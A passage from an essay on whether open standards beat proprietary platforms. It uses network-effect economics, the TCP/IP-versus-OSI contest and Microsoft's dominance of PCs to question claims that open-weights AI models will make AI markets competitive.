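# Do open standards beat proprietary platforms? The record in computing and what it implies for AI markets and oversight

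## What "open" means and why markets settle on one system

Computer systems come in layers. A chip runs an operating system, the operating system runs applications, and a network links the machine to others. Different firms can supply different layers, and each firm can keep its layer to itself or let others copy it, supply it or build on it. A platform is a product that others build on, and its complements are the products that make it worth having, such as the applications for an operating system. Platforms controlled by one company have repeatedly competed with rivals that anyone could use or supply. The Internet displaced proprietary online services such as CompuServe. Linux, an operating system whose code anyone may copy and change, displaced much of the proprietary Unix that computer makers used to sell with their servers.

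People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become an open and competitive business often cite these two victories. The belief that open systems prevail is older than its use in AI, and *Are "Closed Systems" an Antitrust Problem?* (Kaiser, 2011) collected several statements of it. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, held that closed "walled gardens" could never match the open Web for diversity and innovation, and Jonathan Rosenberg of Google wrote that "open systems win".

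### The claim about AI

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Meta had just released Llama 3.1, a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone could download. Zuckerberg recalled that the big technology companies had each developed a closed version of Unix, and that Linux overtook these versions because it cost less and developers could modify it freely. He expected AI to go the same way. Meta has since changed course, but people still make this argument.

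A Google engineer had made a similar case a year earlier, as a warning to his own employer. In an April 2023 memo, Luke Sernau, whom Fortune (2023) named as the author, told colleagues that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", the investor Warren Buffett's word for a lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

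Sernau's evidence was about six weeks of work by outsiders on LLaMA, an earlier Meta model whose weights had leaked at the start of March. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, and could produce a customised version for about $100. Sernau inferred that nobody would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He also appealed to history: "The modern internet runs on open source for a reason."

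Sernau's evidence was weaker than his conclusion suggested. The claim that Vicuna, a $300 variant, matched Google's Bard chatbot relied on ratings from another AI model, GPT-4, and Sernau himself called the method suspect. Human judges preferred the open model Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time, but that figure counts every tie in Koala's favor. Most of this low-cost work also started from a model that Meta had paid to train.

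The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly repeated the claim in a 2026 essay. He retold the story of Apache, the free web-server program that beat Netscape's and Microsoft's, and invited readers to compare OpenAI and Anthropic to the losers. He puts less weight on licences than Zuckerberg did. He thinks a market stays open when users can easily swap one component for a better one.

The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj argue in a 2024 working paper, summarized in MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace*, that selling AI takes much more than knowing how a model works. A seller also needs computing power to train and run the model, data that is not public, and expertise in safety, and the large firms hold most of this. Meta alone expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail.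 If they are right, an open model could become the most popular one and leave the market about as concentrated as before.

### Four things people call open

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "open" itself. *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), uses "openness" to mean any easing of restrictions on how third parties use, develop or commercialise an asset. At least four quite different arrangements fit that description.

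"Open" can refer to a published specification, the rules a product must follow to work with other products. If anyone may implement the rules, they form an open standard, whoever wrote them. The best-known example is TCP/IP, the rules for sending data across the Internet. Patents complicate this, because the owner of a patent on a necessary technique may be able to charge everyone who follows the rules. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many shared software projects, therefore treats the patent terms for implementers as one of the defining features of a standard.

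Open source means that anyone may read a program's source code, change it and redistribute it, so outsiders get a working product as well as the rules. The term fits AI models poorly because developers who release a model usually publish its weights without the training data. Others can run and adjust the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. "Open weights" is a more exact name for what Zuckerberg called open source. With a closed model, outsiders can only send requests to a service that the developer or a licensed host runs.

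A company can publish a specification or code for everyone and still revise it without giving outsiders a say. But according to the Linux Foundation, traditional definitions of an open standard require a balanced process in which no party dominates and participants decide by consensus.

A platform's owner can also open it to makers of complementary products while keeping everything else closed. Anyone can write a Windows program without Microsoft's permission, although Microsoft keeps the Windows source code private. Developers for its Xbox game console, however, must go through several stages of approval, as Kaiser notes.

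Open licensing and collaborative development do not always go together. O'Reilly points out that Unix grew as a collaborative project even though AT&T offered it under a proprietary licence. He also notes that OpenOffice, though nominally open source, never attracted much of a community because its code was one large block that outsiders found hard to extend.

### One system, four roles

*Opening Platforms* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2008) clarifies what "open" means by dividing a platform's participants into four roles. End users use the platform, and complementors, such as application developers, add to it. Providers supply it to users, as a PC maker does with Windows. Sponsors develop the underlying technology and normally hold the rights to it. Each role can be open or closed independently of the others.

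| Role | Linux | Windows PC | iPhone |
|---|---|---|---|
| End users | Open | Open to any buyer | Open to any buyer |
| Complementors | Open | Open | Open to developers whose apps Apple approves |
| Providers | Open to anyone | Open to PC makers with a licence | Closed: Apple only |
| Sponsors | Open to outside contributors | Closed: Microsoft only | Closed: Apple only |

Kaiser documents a dispute over which platforms are open, which arose because people were looking at different roles. The legal scholars Jonathan Zittrain and Tim Wu called Windows open, while the Free Software Foundation called it closed. Wu called the iPhone closed when more than 100,000 developers had written over 300,000 applications for it. Kaiser concluded that the labels alone are of little use to a competition authority, which has to examine particular restrictions and whom they exclude. He argued that some restrictions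 help the platform compete. If buyers cannot tell good applications from bad ones, poor applications lower the price of all of them, and a sponsor that screens applications protects the good developers.

Openness in a single role has measurable effects. Giachetti (2026), in *Rivalry enablers in ecosystems*, studied phones and tablets in 190 countries from 2009 to 2019 and found that when the sponsor of the dominant operating system places fewer restrictions on device makers, sales spread across more of them. This happens because small makers no longer face legal barriers to using the system and can modify it to set their devices apart. The effect was stronger where the operating system was more dominant. But Giachetti measured concentration among device makers, so the finding is compatible with one firm controlling the operating system throughout.

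Control can also move between layers. *How open is open enough?* (West, 2003) describes an early industry in which each computer maker controlled all the hardware and software of its machines. Unix and Windows ran on many makers' hardware, which made the machines more alike and passed control to the operating-system vendors. Linux then let users and competitors influence the direction of the operating system.

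### Why users gather on one system

Platform markets often end up with one or two systems. The usual explanation is the network effect, which means that each user gains when others use the same or a compatible product. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) sets out the standard theory. The gain can be direct, as with a telephone, which is more useful when more people have one. It can also come through complements, such as software for a personal computer. Buyers care how many other people own the same type of computer because software firms write more programs for popular machines. The size of the relevant network depends on compatibility, since two firms' users form a single network only if the firms' products work together.

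In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer gets r + v(y) − p from a product, where r is what the product is worth to the buyer on its own, v(y) is the value added by a network of y users, and p is the price. Buyers have to guess how large each network will become before they choose. Katz and Shapiro look for outcomes in which those guesses are correct, and when products are incompatible there may be several. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. With different expectations, the same products and costs can produce a different winner or let several firms share the market.

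For example, suppose two systems sell at the same price. System A is worth 10 to a buyer on its own and System B is worth 7, and each provides additional value equal to 8 times its share of users.

| B's share of users | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 7 |
| 50% | 14 | 11 |
| 70% | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| 100% | 10 | 15 |
| Any share, if A and B are compatible | 18 | 15 |

B overtakes A once 7 + 8s exceeds 10 + 8(1 − s), where s is B's share, which happens when s passes 11/16, or about 69%. From there new buyers choose B because it leads, and each of them adds to the lead. Economists call this tipping. It depends on the size of the network effect. If the network added 3 or less instead of 8, no share would be large enough for B to overtake A, and the better product would win without help from a standard. The size of the effect for AI models is far from obvious. Azoulay and his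 co-authors do count one such effect among the large firms' advantages, which is that a model's users generate data its developer can use to improve it.

A firm can also get past the tipping point by temporarily cutting its price. When B has a 60% share, it is worth 11.8 to new buyers and A is worth 13.2, so a discount of a little more than 1.4 brings them to B. B's owner can withdraw the discount once B's share has passed 69%. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) reached the same result in a formal model, where a temporary price cut can keep a competitor out permanently.

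Once everyone is on B, each user gets 15. Each would get 18 if everyone moved to A, but a user who moves alone gets only 10. Farrell and Saloner call this failure to move "excess inertia" and attribute it to early movers bearing most of the burden of incompatibility during the change. They also describe the opposite failure, in which newcomers rush to a new standard and leave existing users stranded. Switching costs, meaning the money, time and relearning needed to change products, add to the inertia. If each user in the example had to spend more than 3 on converting files and learning new commands, even a coordinated move to A would leave them worse off. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) survey switching costs and network effects as two sources of lock-in, though Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute much of the theory that markets get stuck with inferior products.

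If a common standard makes the two systems compatible, every buyer gets the full 8 whichever system they choose. A then wins by 18 to 15, and B's share no longer matters. Competition shifts from the system to the product, because buyers are again comparing 10 with 7.

A common standard also changes who profits. In a market that has tipped completely to B, B's owner can charge almost 5 more than A before a lone buyer would leave. Under the common standard, A's owner can charge almost 3 more than B, and if the two products were equally good, neither could charge a premium. In Katz and Shapiro's model, the only outcome under full compatibility is that all firms sell equal amounts, and the price falls towards cost as the number of firms grows. This fits their finding that firms with large networks or strong reputations tended to resist compatibility, even when it would benefit society overall.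 Firms with small networks tended to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off, so a company's support for open standards may reflect its market share more than its principles.

### Opening one layer to sell another

*Information Rules* (1999), by Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, explains why a successful firm might give anything away. The firm's reward equals the total value its technology adds to the industry multiplied by the share the firm keeps. Opening the technology tends to raise the total and lower the share.

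Parker and Van Alstyne (2008) model this trade-off in *Managing Platform Ecosystems*. A sponsor gives developers free use of part of its platform, loses the revenue from that part, and collects half of the value that developers create with it. As a simplified example, suppose the platform is worth 100 and developers who receive an amount x of it produce applications worth 20 times the square root of x. A sponsor that opens nothing earns 100. If it opens a quarter, it gives up 25 and collects 50, for a total of 125. If it opens everything, it earns 100 again. Opening part of the platform is most profitable here, but the best share to open depends on how much the platform and the applications are worth. If the applications were worth twice as much, the sponsor would do best to open the whole platform. If the platform were worth 400 instead, the best amount to open would still be 25, or a sixteenth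 of it. Fierce competition among developers also weakens the sponsor's reason to open, because lower prices pass the gains to users and leave less for the sponsor to share in.

However, a later model in *Platform Ecosystems* (Parker, Van Alstyne and Jiang, 2016) shows that as outside developers multiply, a firm does better to rely on them under open contracts than to build everything in-house. The paper notes that Apple, Google and Microsoft, the world's three most valuable companies for a period from 2015, all had large communities of outside developers.

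A firm can profit from openness without sponsoring anything. Suppose a company installs complete computer systems for businesses, and a customer will pay 100 for one. If the software licence costs 30, the installer has 70 left for hardware and services. If the software is free, it has the full 100, and it keeps the extra 30 unless competitors force the price down. The company therefore has good reason to help pay for free software that it will never sell.

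Sernau recommended something close to this to Google. He called Meta the one clear winner from the leak of its own model, because outsiders were now improving a design that Meta could build into its products for free. He also cited Chrome and Android as cases in which Google had gained by owning the platform where others innovate. Zuckerberg openly used the same reasoning in 2024. He wrote that releasing models did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to them was not its business, and he complained about the fees and rules that Apple imposed on developers who depended on its platform.

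A sponsor with such motives can close the platform again when those motives change. Azoulay and his co-authors warned in 2024 that Meta might do this, citing Google's tightening of access to Android as a precedent. Eisenmann and colleagues describe a more general drift towards a hybrid in which one party controls the technology and many firms supply it to users. They argue that shared platforms tend to acquire a controlling sponsor over time, while proprietary platforms tend to take on more providers.

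An open layer can therefore beat its rivals while the money and the power to set terms go elsewhere. Saying that "open won" in any case in computing leaves out most of the story. We also need to know what was open and to whom, who paid for it and what they were selling, which system users ended up on, and who earned the profits in the layer above.

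## The Internet's protocols against OSI

The Internet's TCP/IP protocols eventually replaced the proprietary networks that computer makers sold in the 1970s. IBM launched its Systems Network Architecture (SNA) in 1974, and the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had DECnet. Machines on one could not communicate with machines on the other. In the 1980s, TCP/IP's main rival to succeed these networks was another open standard, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). An international committee wrote OSI to loosen the hold of IBM and the telephone monopolies on networking, and most governments and large companies expected it to prevail. By the mid-1990s it had collapsed. TCP/IP's success over proprietary networks fits the claim that open systems win, but openness alone cannot explain it, because OSI was open too.

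### Two standards from one defeat

Both TCP/IP and OSI rest on packet switching, in which one computer cuts a message into small blocks and another reassembles them. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened the first network of this kind, the ARPANET, in 1969. Engineers soon disagreed about how packets should travel. Louis Pouzin, who led the French research network Cyclades, wanted datagrams, packets that each carry their own destination and travel separately, with no need to set up a connection first. IBM and the telephone monopolies preferred virtual circuits, which suited their existing businesses. In a virtual circuit, the network sets up a path before any data moves, as it does for a telephone call. John Day, who designed ARPANET protocols and later worked on OSI, wrote in *OSI and alternate reality* (2024) that X.25, the telephone engineers' standard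 for virtual circuits, was an attempt to preserve their monopoly.

American, British and French researchers formed the International Network Working Group in 1972, with Vint Cerf as its first chairman, to promote datagrams. By 1975 they had agreed on a proposal. *INWG #96* (2011), by Alexander McKenzie, an active member of the group, describes it as a synthesis of three earlier designs. Cerf and Pouzin submitted the proposal to the CCITT, the international body for telecommunications standards. The telephone engineers who dominated the CCITT rejected it as too risky and untested, and a year later the CCITT published X.25.

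*OSI: The Internet That Wasn't* (2013), an IEEE Spectrum article by the historian Andrew Russell, traces the later rivalry to this rejection. Cerf resigned as chairman and joined Robert Kahn at ARPA. The two had already published a design that drew on Pouzin's datagrams, and they developed it into TCP/IP with a small community of ARPA contractors. Many of the group's other members looked for a more receptive standards body. In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry, with French and American support, asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for a committee on "network standards needed for open working". ISO agreed, and the committee's work became OSI.

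### A committee that anyone could join

The committee's chairman, the American database expert Charles Bachman, started from a reference model that divided networking into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as e-mail at the top. Separate groups could then write the protocols for each layer. The plan appealed to companies like General Motors, which had dozens of plants full of incompatible equipment. But every protocol had to pass four formal stages, and any interested party had the right to take part. The first full meeting took place in 1978, and ISO published the reference model in 1984.

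IBM was one of the interested parties, and the open process gave it a legitimate seat from which to delay a standard that threatened it. Day recalled in a 2008 book that when delegates quarrelled over their shares of the market, IBM's representatives "played them like a violin". In *The Great Debate* (2026) he says the company tried to stonewall everything. But IBM also spent heavily on its own OSI products, so it stood to gain something if the delays failed.

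The telephone engineers may have done more damage. ISO decided to develop OSI jointly with the CCITT, which had turned down datagrams in 1975, and Day says he predicted then that the project would fail. The CCITT's side wanted X.25 and no datagrams, and according to Day, the US delegation had to threaten to walk out before the others would add datagrams to the reference model. OSI ended up with both methods, along with five classes of protocol for the layer that carries data from one computer to another. Maathuis and Smit, in *The Battle Between Standards* (2003), quote a trade journalist who reported that a complete test of one such protocol would take 100 million scenarios, a number of combinations that 27 independent yes-or-no options are enough to produce.

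Dave Crocker, who managed the development of commercial TCP/IP and OSI software in the late 1980s, explained the difference simply in a mailing-list thread about Russell's article (Crocker, 2013). In his account, engineers in both camps were capable and arrived with long lists of requirements. OSI's committees tried to satisfy every requirement. The Internet's engineers looked for the requirements that the lists had in common, delivered those, and added more once people were using them.

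OSI was more open than TCP/IP by the traditional test of a balanced process, since TCP/IP was developed by the contractors of a single government agency. But OSI's committees were not especially welcoming to small firms. Karl Auerbach (2026) recalls, in the same discussion as Day, that his small company considered joining and found entry fees suited to companies of IBM's size.

### Working code and the money behind it

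TCP/IP was much easier to obtain than OSI. ARPA and the Defense Communications Agency paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including the version of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley, which many universities used. *Internet Ascendant, Part 1* (2020) reports that Heidi Heiden, who worked on the military's data networks, set aside $20 million for computer makers that would add TCP/IP to their machines. Anyone could download the TCP/IP specifications for free, while ISO held the copyright in OSI's documents and sold them on paper, one copy at a time. Carl Malamud, who wrote a book on the OSI-era version of DECnet, spent thousands of dollars on specifications. He calls the book "paperware about vaporware" in *Quantifying OSI* (2026), a thread on the Internet History mailing list.

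Malamud had started the thread to find out how much OSI cost. He knew of 25 million ECU (the euro's predecessor) from the European Union, but nobody could supply a total. Brian Carpenter, who ran networks for physicists in the 1980s, replied that DEC had invested many millions and that the right unit for the whole effort was probably the "gigadollar". Carpenter (2026) also says that Europe's national research networks spent large fractions of their budgets preparing for OSI. Bill Nowicki (2026), a former engineer at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, remembers the company spending much more on OSI than on TCP/IP through the 1980s. Sun's marketing staff thought customers would pay for OSI. TCP/IP came free with the operating system, and hardware sales covered its cost.

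These are recollections from decades later, but they agree that OSI did not fail for lack of money. The Internet's smaller subsidies went into software that people could run immediately. Sun then had a motive to give away a complement, as described in the previous section, because free networking made its computers more useful.

OSI's software came late or not at all. Crocker calls it vaporware. Carpenter thinks that is unfair to a community whose vision attracted people with real problems, but he also says that OSI was not ready in 1989, when physicists needed it for a new particle collider, and that they used TCP/IP instead. Heiden told a conference in 1990 that OSI would be ready for production in 1992. Crocker's customers had stopped waiting by then. When he asked them, including ISO itself, what tools they needed to move from TCP/IP to OSI, they said they needed tools to move from OSI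 to TCP/IP.

The personal computer widened the gap between TCP/IP and OSI. Crépin-Leblond (2025), in *Why did TCP win?*, recalls that Imperial College London could not find OSI software that was easy to install on a PC, so a PC had to imitate a terminal and connect to a mainframe. By the early 1990s, cheap or free TCP/IP programs ran on ordinary PCs, and file transfer and remote login mostly worked right after installation.

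### Two ways to require a protocol

Governments also tried to impose a standard by order. The US Defense Department adopted TCP/IP as a standard in 1980, and on 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's old protocol. Any site that had not switched lost its normal connection. Because everyone switched on the same date, no site had the disadvantage of moving first. The engineers had planned the change for years, and it went fairly smoothly.

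In 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF) was building a network to connect five supercomputer centres. That year it required universities that took its money for an Internet connection to use TCP/IP and open the connection to all "qualified users", so each grant could bring in a whole campus.

At the same time, the American government was preparing to abandon TCP/IP. The National Research Council recommended in 1985 that the Defense Department move to OSI, and the department agreed. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI products starting in August 1990. The order relied on a list of approved OSI protocols, the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP).

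Cerf and Mills (1990), in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP*, described how little the order required. It applied to new networks and major upgrades, and left existing equipment alone. Agencies could also buy other protocols and run them on the same network. Agency heads could waive the rule if OSI would obstruct their agency's mission or cost too much. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued the profile, had no responsibility for enforcing it. Cerf had obvious reasons to read the order narrowly, but his co-author worked at NIST. The revised order, NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), also allowed agencies to buy other protocols, including proprietary ones, "for the indefinite future".

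| | ARPANET, 1983 | NSF grants, 1985 | Purchasing order, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Sites on the ARPANET | Universities that took NSF money for a connection | Federal agencies buying network products |
| What they had to do | Run TCP/IP | Run TCP/IP and admit all qualified users | Buy OSI products where these could do the job |
| Other protocols | ARPA dropped the old one | TCP/IP only on the NSF's network | Agencies could go on buying them |
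| Cost of refusing | Loss of the normal connection | Loss of the grant | No penalty from NIST |

An agency could therefore comply with the purchasing order by including some OSI software in its purchases and then keep using TCP/IP. The software was of limited use at first because the initial profile covered only two applications, e-mail and file transfer. Agencies did not have to ask for OSI's remote login until October 1992.

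The orders also differed in what an organisation gained by complying. A university that installed TCP/IP could reach everyone already on the network, whereas an agency that installed OSI software could reach only other organisations that had installed it too, and the order set no date for any of them to switch it on.

A stricter order would probably have met the same difficulty. European governments kept to an "OSI-only" policy until 1994, and users got around it. Maathuis and Smit reproduce a 1989 magazine report that users had forced the Dutch research network, SURFnet, to permit TCP/IP, and that enthusiasts on its British counterpart, Janet, were quietly breaking the rules. ARPA and the NSF could attach a condition to a network that people wanted to join, and OSI's supporters had no comparable network. NIST ended the American requirement in May 1995. Its notice, *Approval of Federal Information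 Processing Standards Publications* (1995), let agencies choose among open standards, including the Internet's.

Businesses took longer than universities to adopt TCP/IP. Until 1992 the NSF barred commercial traffic from its backbone, the high-speed lines that joined regional networks. Maathuis and Smit cite a market survey of multinational companies in which TCP/IP carried 15% of network traffic in 1989 and 18% in 1991, while OSI carried 2% and then about 4%. Other protocols carried the remaining 78% in 1991, and most of these were presumably proprietary. So TCP/IP was well ahead of OSI in these companies before either had displaced SNA and DECnet. Crépin-Leblond demonstrated TCP/IP to firms in the City of London in 1993 and 1994 and found most of them still on proprietary protocols. Some were uneasy about a product that did not come from DEC or IBM.

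The balance then shifted quickly toward the Internet. The NSF admitted commercial traffic in 1992, and from 1993 the Mosaic web browser attracted millions of people to the Internet. The number of countries using OSI stopped growing at 31 in January 1993, and European governments gave up their policy the following year.

### Did the better standard win?

Network effects could let a worse standard win because it started early. The economist Paul David made the best-known argument of this kind in 1985, about the QWERTY keyboard. In David's account, QWERTY survived although a faster layout existed, because typists had already learned it and offices bought machines to suit the typists. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the evidence for the faster layout was poor. They also examined other contests, such as VHS against Beta in video formats, and found none in which a worse product had beaten a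 better one.

Both sides accept path dependence, the influence of earlier choices on later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis divide it into three degrees:

- **First degree:** a past decision persists but was a sensible one. A family may buy a house knowing it will be a little too big at first and a little too small later.
- **Second degree:** people choose with incomplete information and later discover that another choice would have been better.
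- **Third degree:** a better alternative is available, people know about it, and they still end up with the worse one.

They count only the third degree as an avoidable inefficiency. To exclude network effects from the comparison, they call standard A superior to standard B if A is worth more to every consumer whenever the two have equal market shares. In the previous section's numerical example, A is worth 3 more than B at any equal share, yet buyers choose B once its share passes 69%. This would be third-degree path dependence if the buyers had known about A all along.

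Maathuis and Smit examined TCP/IP's victory over OSI using Liebowitz and Margolis's method, which relies on what expert reviewers wrote in technical magazines while buyers were still choosing. The reviews were mixed. William Stallings, a writer on networking, judged in 1988 that TCP/IP's programs for e-mail, file transfer and remote login were years behind OSI's. Government reports in 1994 found the Internet badly exposed to security threats and short of addresses. But reviewers also found OSI slow, expensive and late. Some suppliers left out parts of OSI to save money, and their products then didn't work with other suppliers' products.

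Maathuis and Smit concluded that TCP/IP was the better choice in many respects at the time, which rules out third-degree path dependence. They also rejected second-degree path dependence, because people still thought the choice had been right. At most, they thought, users had knowingly accepted some weaknesses, such as poor security, which is only first-degree path dependence.

They admit that reviewers may not have kept network effects out of their judgements, and this is a bigger problem than they suggest. Their list of TCP/IP's advantages includes the widespread expertise that came from its large installed base. A comparison at equal market shares should exclude that expertise. The list also includes TCP/IP's availability, which is harder to classify. A protocol that a network manager cannot yet buy is worse for that manager, however good its design, but TCP/IP was available early partly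 because ARPA had paid for the software.

In two cases, users left an established network. SURFnet added its own TCP/IP backbone in 1992 and published measurements showing that TCP/IP traffic moved nearly five times faster on it than over X.25. This is fair evidence that operators will move to something clearly better, although SURFnet was also moving towards the larger network. The ARPANET dropped its old protocol in 1983 on its owner's orders, so it shows only that a network's owner can make everyone move.

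Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz (2013), in *The History of the Internet*, interpret the outcome the opposite way. They argue that the ARPANET was one of many networks, and not a particularly large one, and that historical accidents tipped the market towards TCP/IP. Noel Chiappa (2013), an Internet engineer, considered Russell's history largely accurate but too concerned with how committees worked. He stressed TCP/IP's early lead, arguing that the average user did not care how many transport protocols OSI had and joined the network that already had the most people.

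Chiappa later suggested looking at organisations that had no outside connection and could have used any protocol internally. He thought TCP/IP appealed to them because it ran on many kinds of machine and belonged to no single company. But he noted that Novell's proprietary NetWare was a big success in the same period. A closed product could do very well where the size of the outside network did not matter. This suggests that TCP/IP's early lead was important, though much of that lead came from having working software before OSI did.

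Russell had changed his account before any of this criticism. His 2006 article treated OSI as a foil for the Internet, but Day then told him that he had missed much of the story. The 2013 version is more sympathetic to OSI, and Crocker objected to its description of a revolt among the Internet's engineers in 1992. Internet addresses had 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and the engineers could see that the network would need more. The Internet Activities Board, a small group of senior engineers, favoured a replacement from OSI. Hundreds of engineers protested at a meeting that July and removed several of their leaders. Russell presents this as prejudice against OSI. Crocker, who sat on the engineers' steering group, calls that a gross mischaracterisation. He thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance against the other candidates, and says the engineers rebelled because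 the board chose it before the engineers had finished comparing them.

The engineers defined their own replacement, IPv6, in 1996. Maathuis and Smit cited it as a sign that users could fix TCP/IP's faults later, but in 2013 IPv6 carried only about 1% of Internet traffic. Users evidently found it hard to leave the existing network, even for an improved version of the same standard.

### Who earned the money

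Nobody could charge for TCP/IP itself, so the profits went to companies that sold products and services that worked with it. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) credits much of the Internet's growth to start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco, which tested competing standards, explained the new products to customers and built the equipment that large organisations needed to connect their networks. American revenue from computer communications rose from about $46 million in 1970 to $4.9 billion in 1988.

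Most of the companies that gained from the Internet's success were American. Landweber (2015), in *Untold Internet*, blames other governments, which favoured OSI and in many cases refused to fund Internet research. He says they wasted billions of dollars and left the commercial benefits largely to US industry. Landweber helped build one of the early TCP/IP networks, so he is hardly neutral, but his account of who benefited fits the rise of the US company Cisco, which mainly sold routers, devices that pass data between networks.

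| Year | Cisco's sales | 3Com's sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $649 million | $723 million |
| 1996 | $4.1 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 2001 | $22.3 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 2004 | $18.9 billion | $932 million |

Cisco was briefly the most valuable company in the world, even though any competitor could implement the same protocols. By the early 1990s, Imperial College was using free software to turn cheap PCs into routers. Two companies' sales cannot measure concentration across a whole industry, but the open standard did not stop Cisco from growing about twenty times as large as a competitor that had recently outsold it.

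## Desktop operating systems: open hardware and a closed Windows

Cisco made its fortune selling equipment for an open standard, but in personal computers the largest profits went to Microsoft, which owned a closed operating system that ran on open hardware. From the mid-1980s any manufacturer could build a machine compatible with IBM's Personal Computer (PC), and many did. Nearly all of these machines ran Microsoft's MS-DOS and later Windows, and only Microsoft could change these systems or set their prices.

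### How IBM lost control of the PC

IBM wanted its first PC on the market within a year, which ruled out its usual practice of making almost everything itself. Patty McHugh, who designed the main circuit board, recalls in ITPro's *The true story behind the IBM Personal Computer* that the team had to use off-the-shelf components. The only proprietary chip on the board held the BIOS (basic input/output system), the software through which an operating system communicates with the hardware. The Computer History Museum notes that IBM also published details of the design.

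IBM also got its operating system from outside. *The IBM PC, Part 2* reports that in August 1980 Jack Sams of IBM told Microsoft, then the leading supplier of the BASIC programming language, that IBM planned to offer CP/M, a system already popular with businesses. But IBM could not agree terms with CP/M's maker and asked Microsoft to supply an operating system as well, according to Living Computers' *IBM Personal Computer*. Microsoft bought a program called QDOS for $50,000, according to TechSpot, and adapted it. IBM sold the result as PC DOS, while Microsoft kept the right to license it to other manufacturers and did so under the name MS-DOS.

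IBM had sold 750,000 PCs by the end of 1983, and software companies wrote programs for them. A competitor who wanted to run the same programs could buy the same processor from Intel and the same operating system from Microsoft, but not the BIOS. Copying IBM's code would have infringed its copyright, so Compaq and others used a "clean room". One team studied the BIOS and wrote a specification of what it did, and a second team wrote new code from the specification alone. By 1984, according to *IBM PC introduced, August 12, 1981*, Phoenix offered anyone a license to a compatible BIOS for $100,000 plus a royalty.

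DEC's Rainbow 100 ran MS-DOS and improved on the IBM PC in several ways, but it failed because too many PC programs would not run on it. IBM later found that it had little control left over the PC's design. In 1987 it introduced a new line of PCs with a proprietary connector for expansion cards, and charged other manufacturers to use it. Those manufacturers extended the old connector instead, and most buyers stayed with them. IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005.

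### Where the profit went

Clone makers bought the same parts and sold nearly identical machines, so they competed on price. They had no good substitute for Windows and few for Intel's processors. In its financial year to June 1999, Microsoft earned $7.8 billion on sales of $19.7 billion, a margin of nearly 40%. Intel earned about 25% on its sales that year, while Dell, one of the most successful PC makers, earned less than 7%. Microsoft's figure includes Office and other programs, and software costs almost nothing to copy, so the comparison exaggerates what Windows alone was worth. But the PC makers clearly kept little of the value of the open design.

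The Justice Department and a group of states brought an antitrust case against Microsoft in 1998. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* (1999) in that case describe how freely the company could set prices. Microsoft ignored the prices of competing operating systems when it priced Windows 98. An internal study found that it could have charged $49 for an upgrade, but that $89 would bring in the most revenue. This implies that at least 55% of the people who would have paid $49 were willing to pay $89. Microsoft also charged manufacturers different prices depending on how well they cooperated. IBM and Gateway, which had resisted some of its demands, paid more than Compaq, Dell and Hewlett-Packard.

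Competition among PC makers helped Microsoft by lowering PC prices, which attracted more buyers. Each new machine needed its own copy of Windows because the licence did not allow owners to transfer a copy from an old one. Windows was also a small part of the price of a PC, so even a large increase in the price of Windows hardly affected what the buyer paid.

### The applications barrier to entry

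Microsoft had supplied more than 90% of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs in every year of the previous decade, and at least 95% in the last couple of years. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson attributed this to the network effect that works through complements, which he called the "applications barrier to entry". Buyers wanted a system that would also run programs they might need later. Developers had high fixed costs to recover, so they wrote first for the system with the most users.

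Suppose that one user in a hundred will buy a program for $50, and that converting it to another operating system costs $1 million. On a system with 100 million users, the program brings in $50 million. On a new system with 1 million users, it would bring in $500,000, half the cost of conversion. The new system needs 2 million users before the conversion breaks even, but attracting them will be hard without the program. Each developer would therefore gain if other developers converted their programs first and drew users to the new system.

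The judge acknowledged that a few developers will take the risk of writing for a new system, because the first word processor on it, for example, has all of that system's users to itself. Once each main category has a program, however, this incentive disappears, and the new system still offers far less choice than Windows. It may survive in a niche without ever putting pressure on the price of Windows.

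| Operating system | Applications found | Users or share of Intel-compatible PCs |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | More than 70,000 | At least 95% |
| Apple's Mac OS | More than 12,000 | Ran only on Apple's computers |
| IBM's OS/2 Warp | About 2,500 at its peak | 10% at its peak |
| BeOS, for multimedia work | About 1,000 | About 750,000 users, nearly all with Windows too |
| Linux | No count | 10 to 15 million users, most of them running servers |

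These numbers are rough, since OS/2 could hardly have reached 10% if Microsoft stayed above 90% every year. A critic at the libertarian Cato Institute disputed the 70,000 figure because he found only 8,301 "productivity" programs on Amazon. After he removed duplicates and programs for other systems, no more than 1,300 remained for Windows. But Amazon would have missed much of the specialised software that businesses bought directly or wrote themselves, and removing entries in the same way would also have shortened the lists for the Mac and OS/2.

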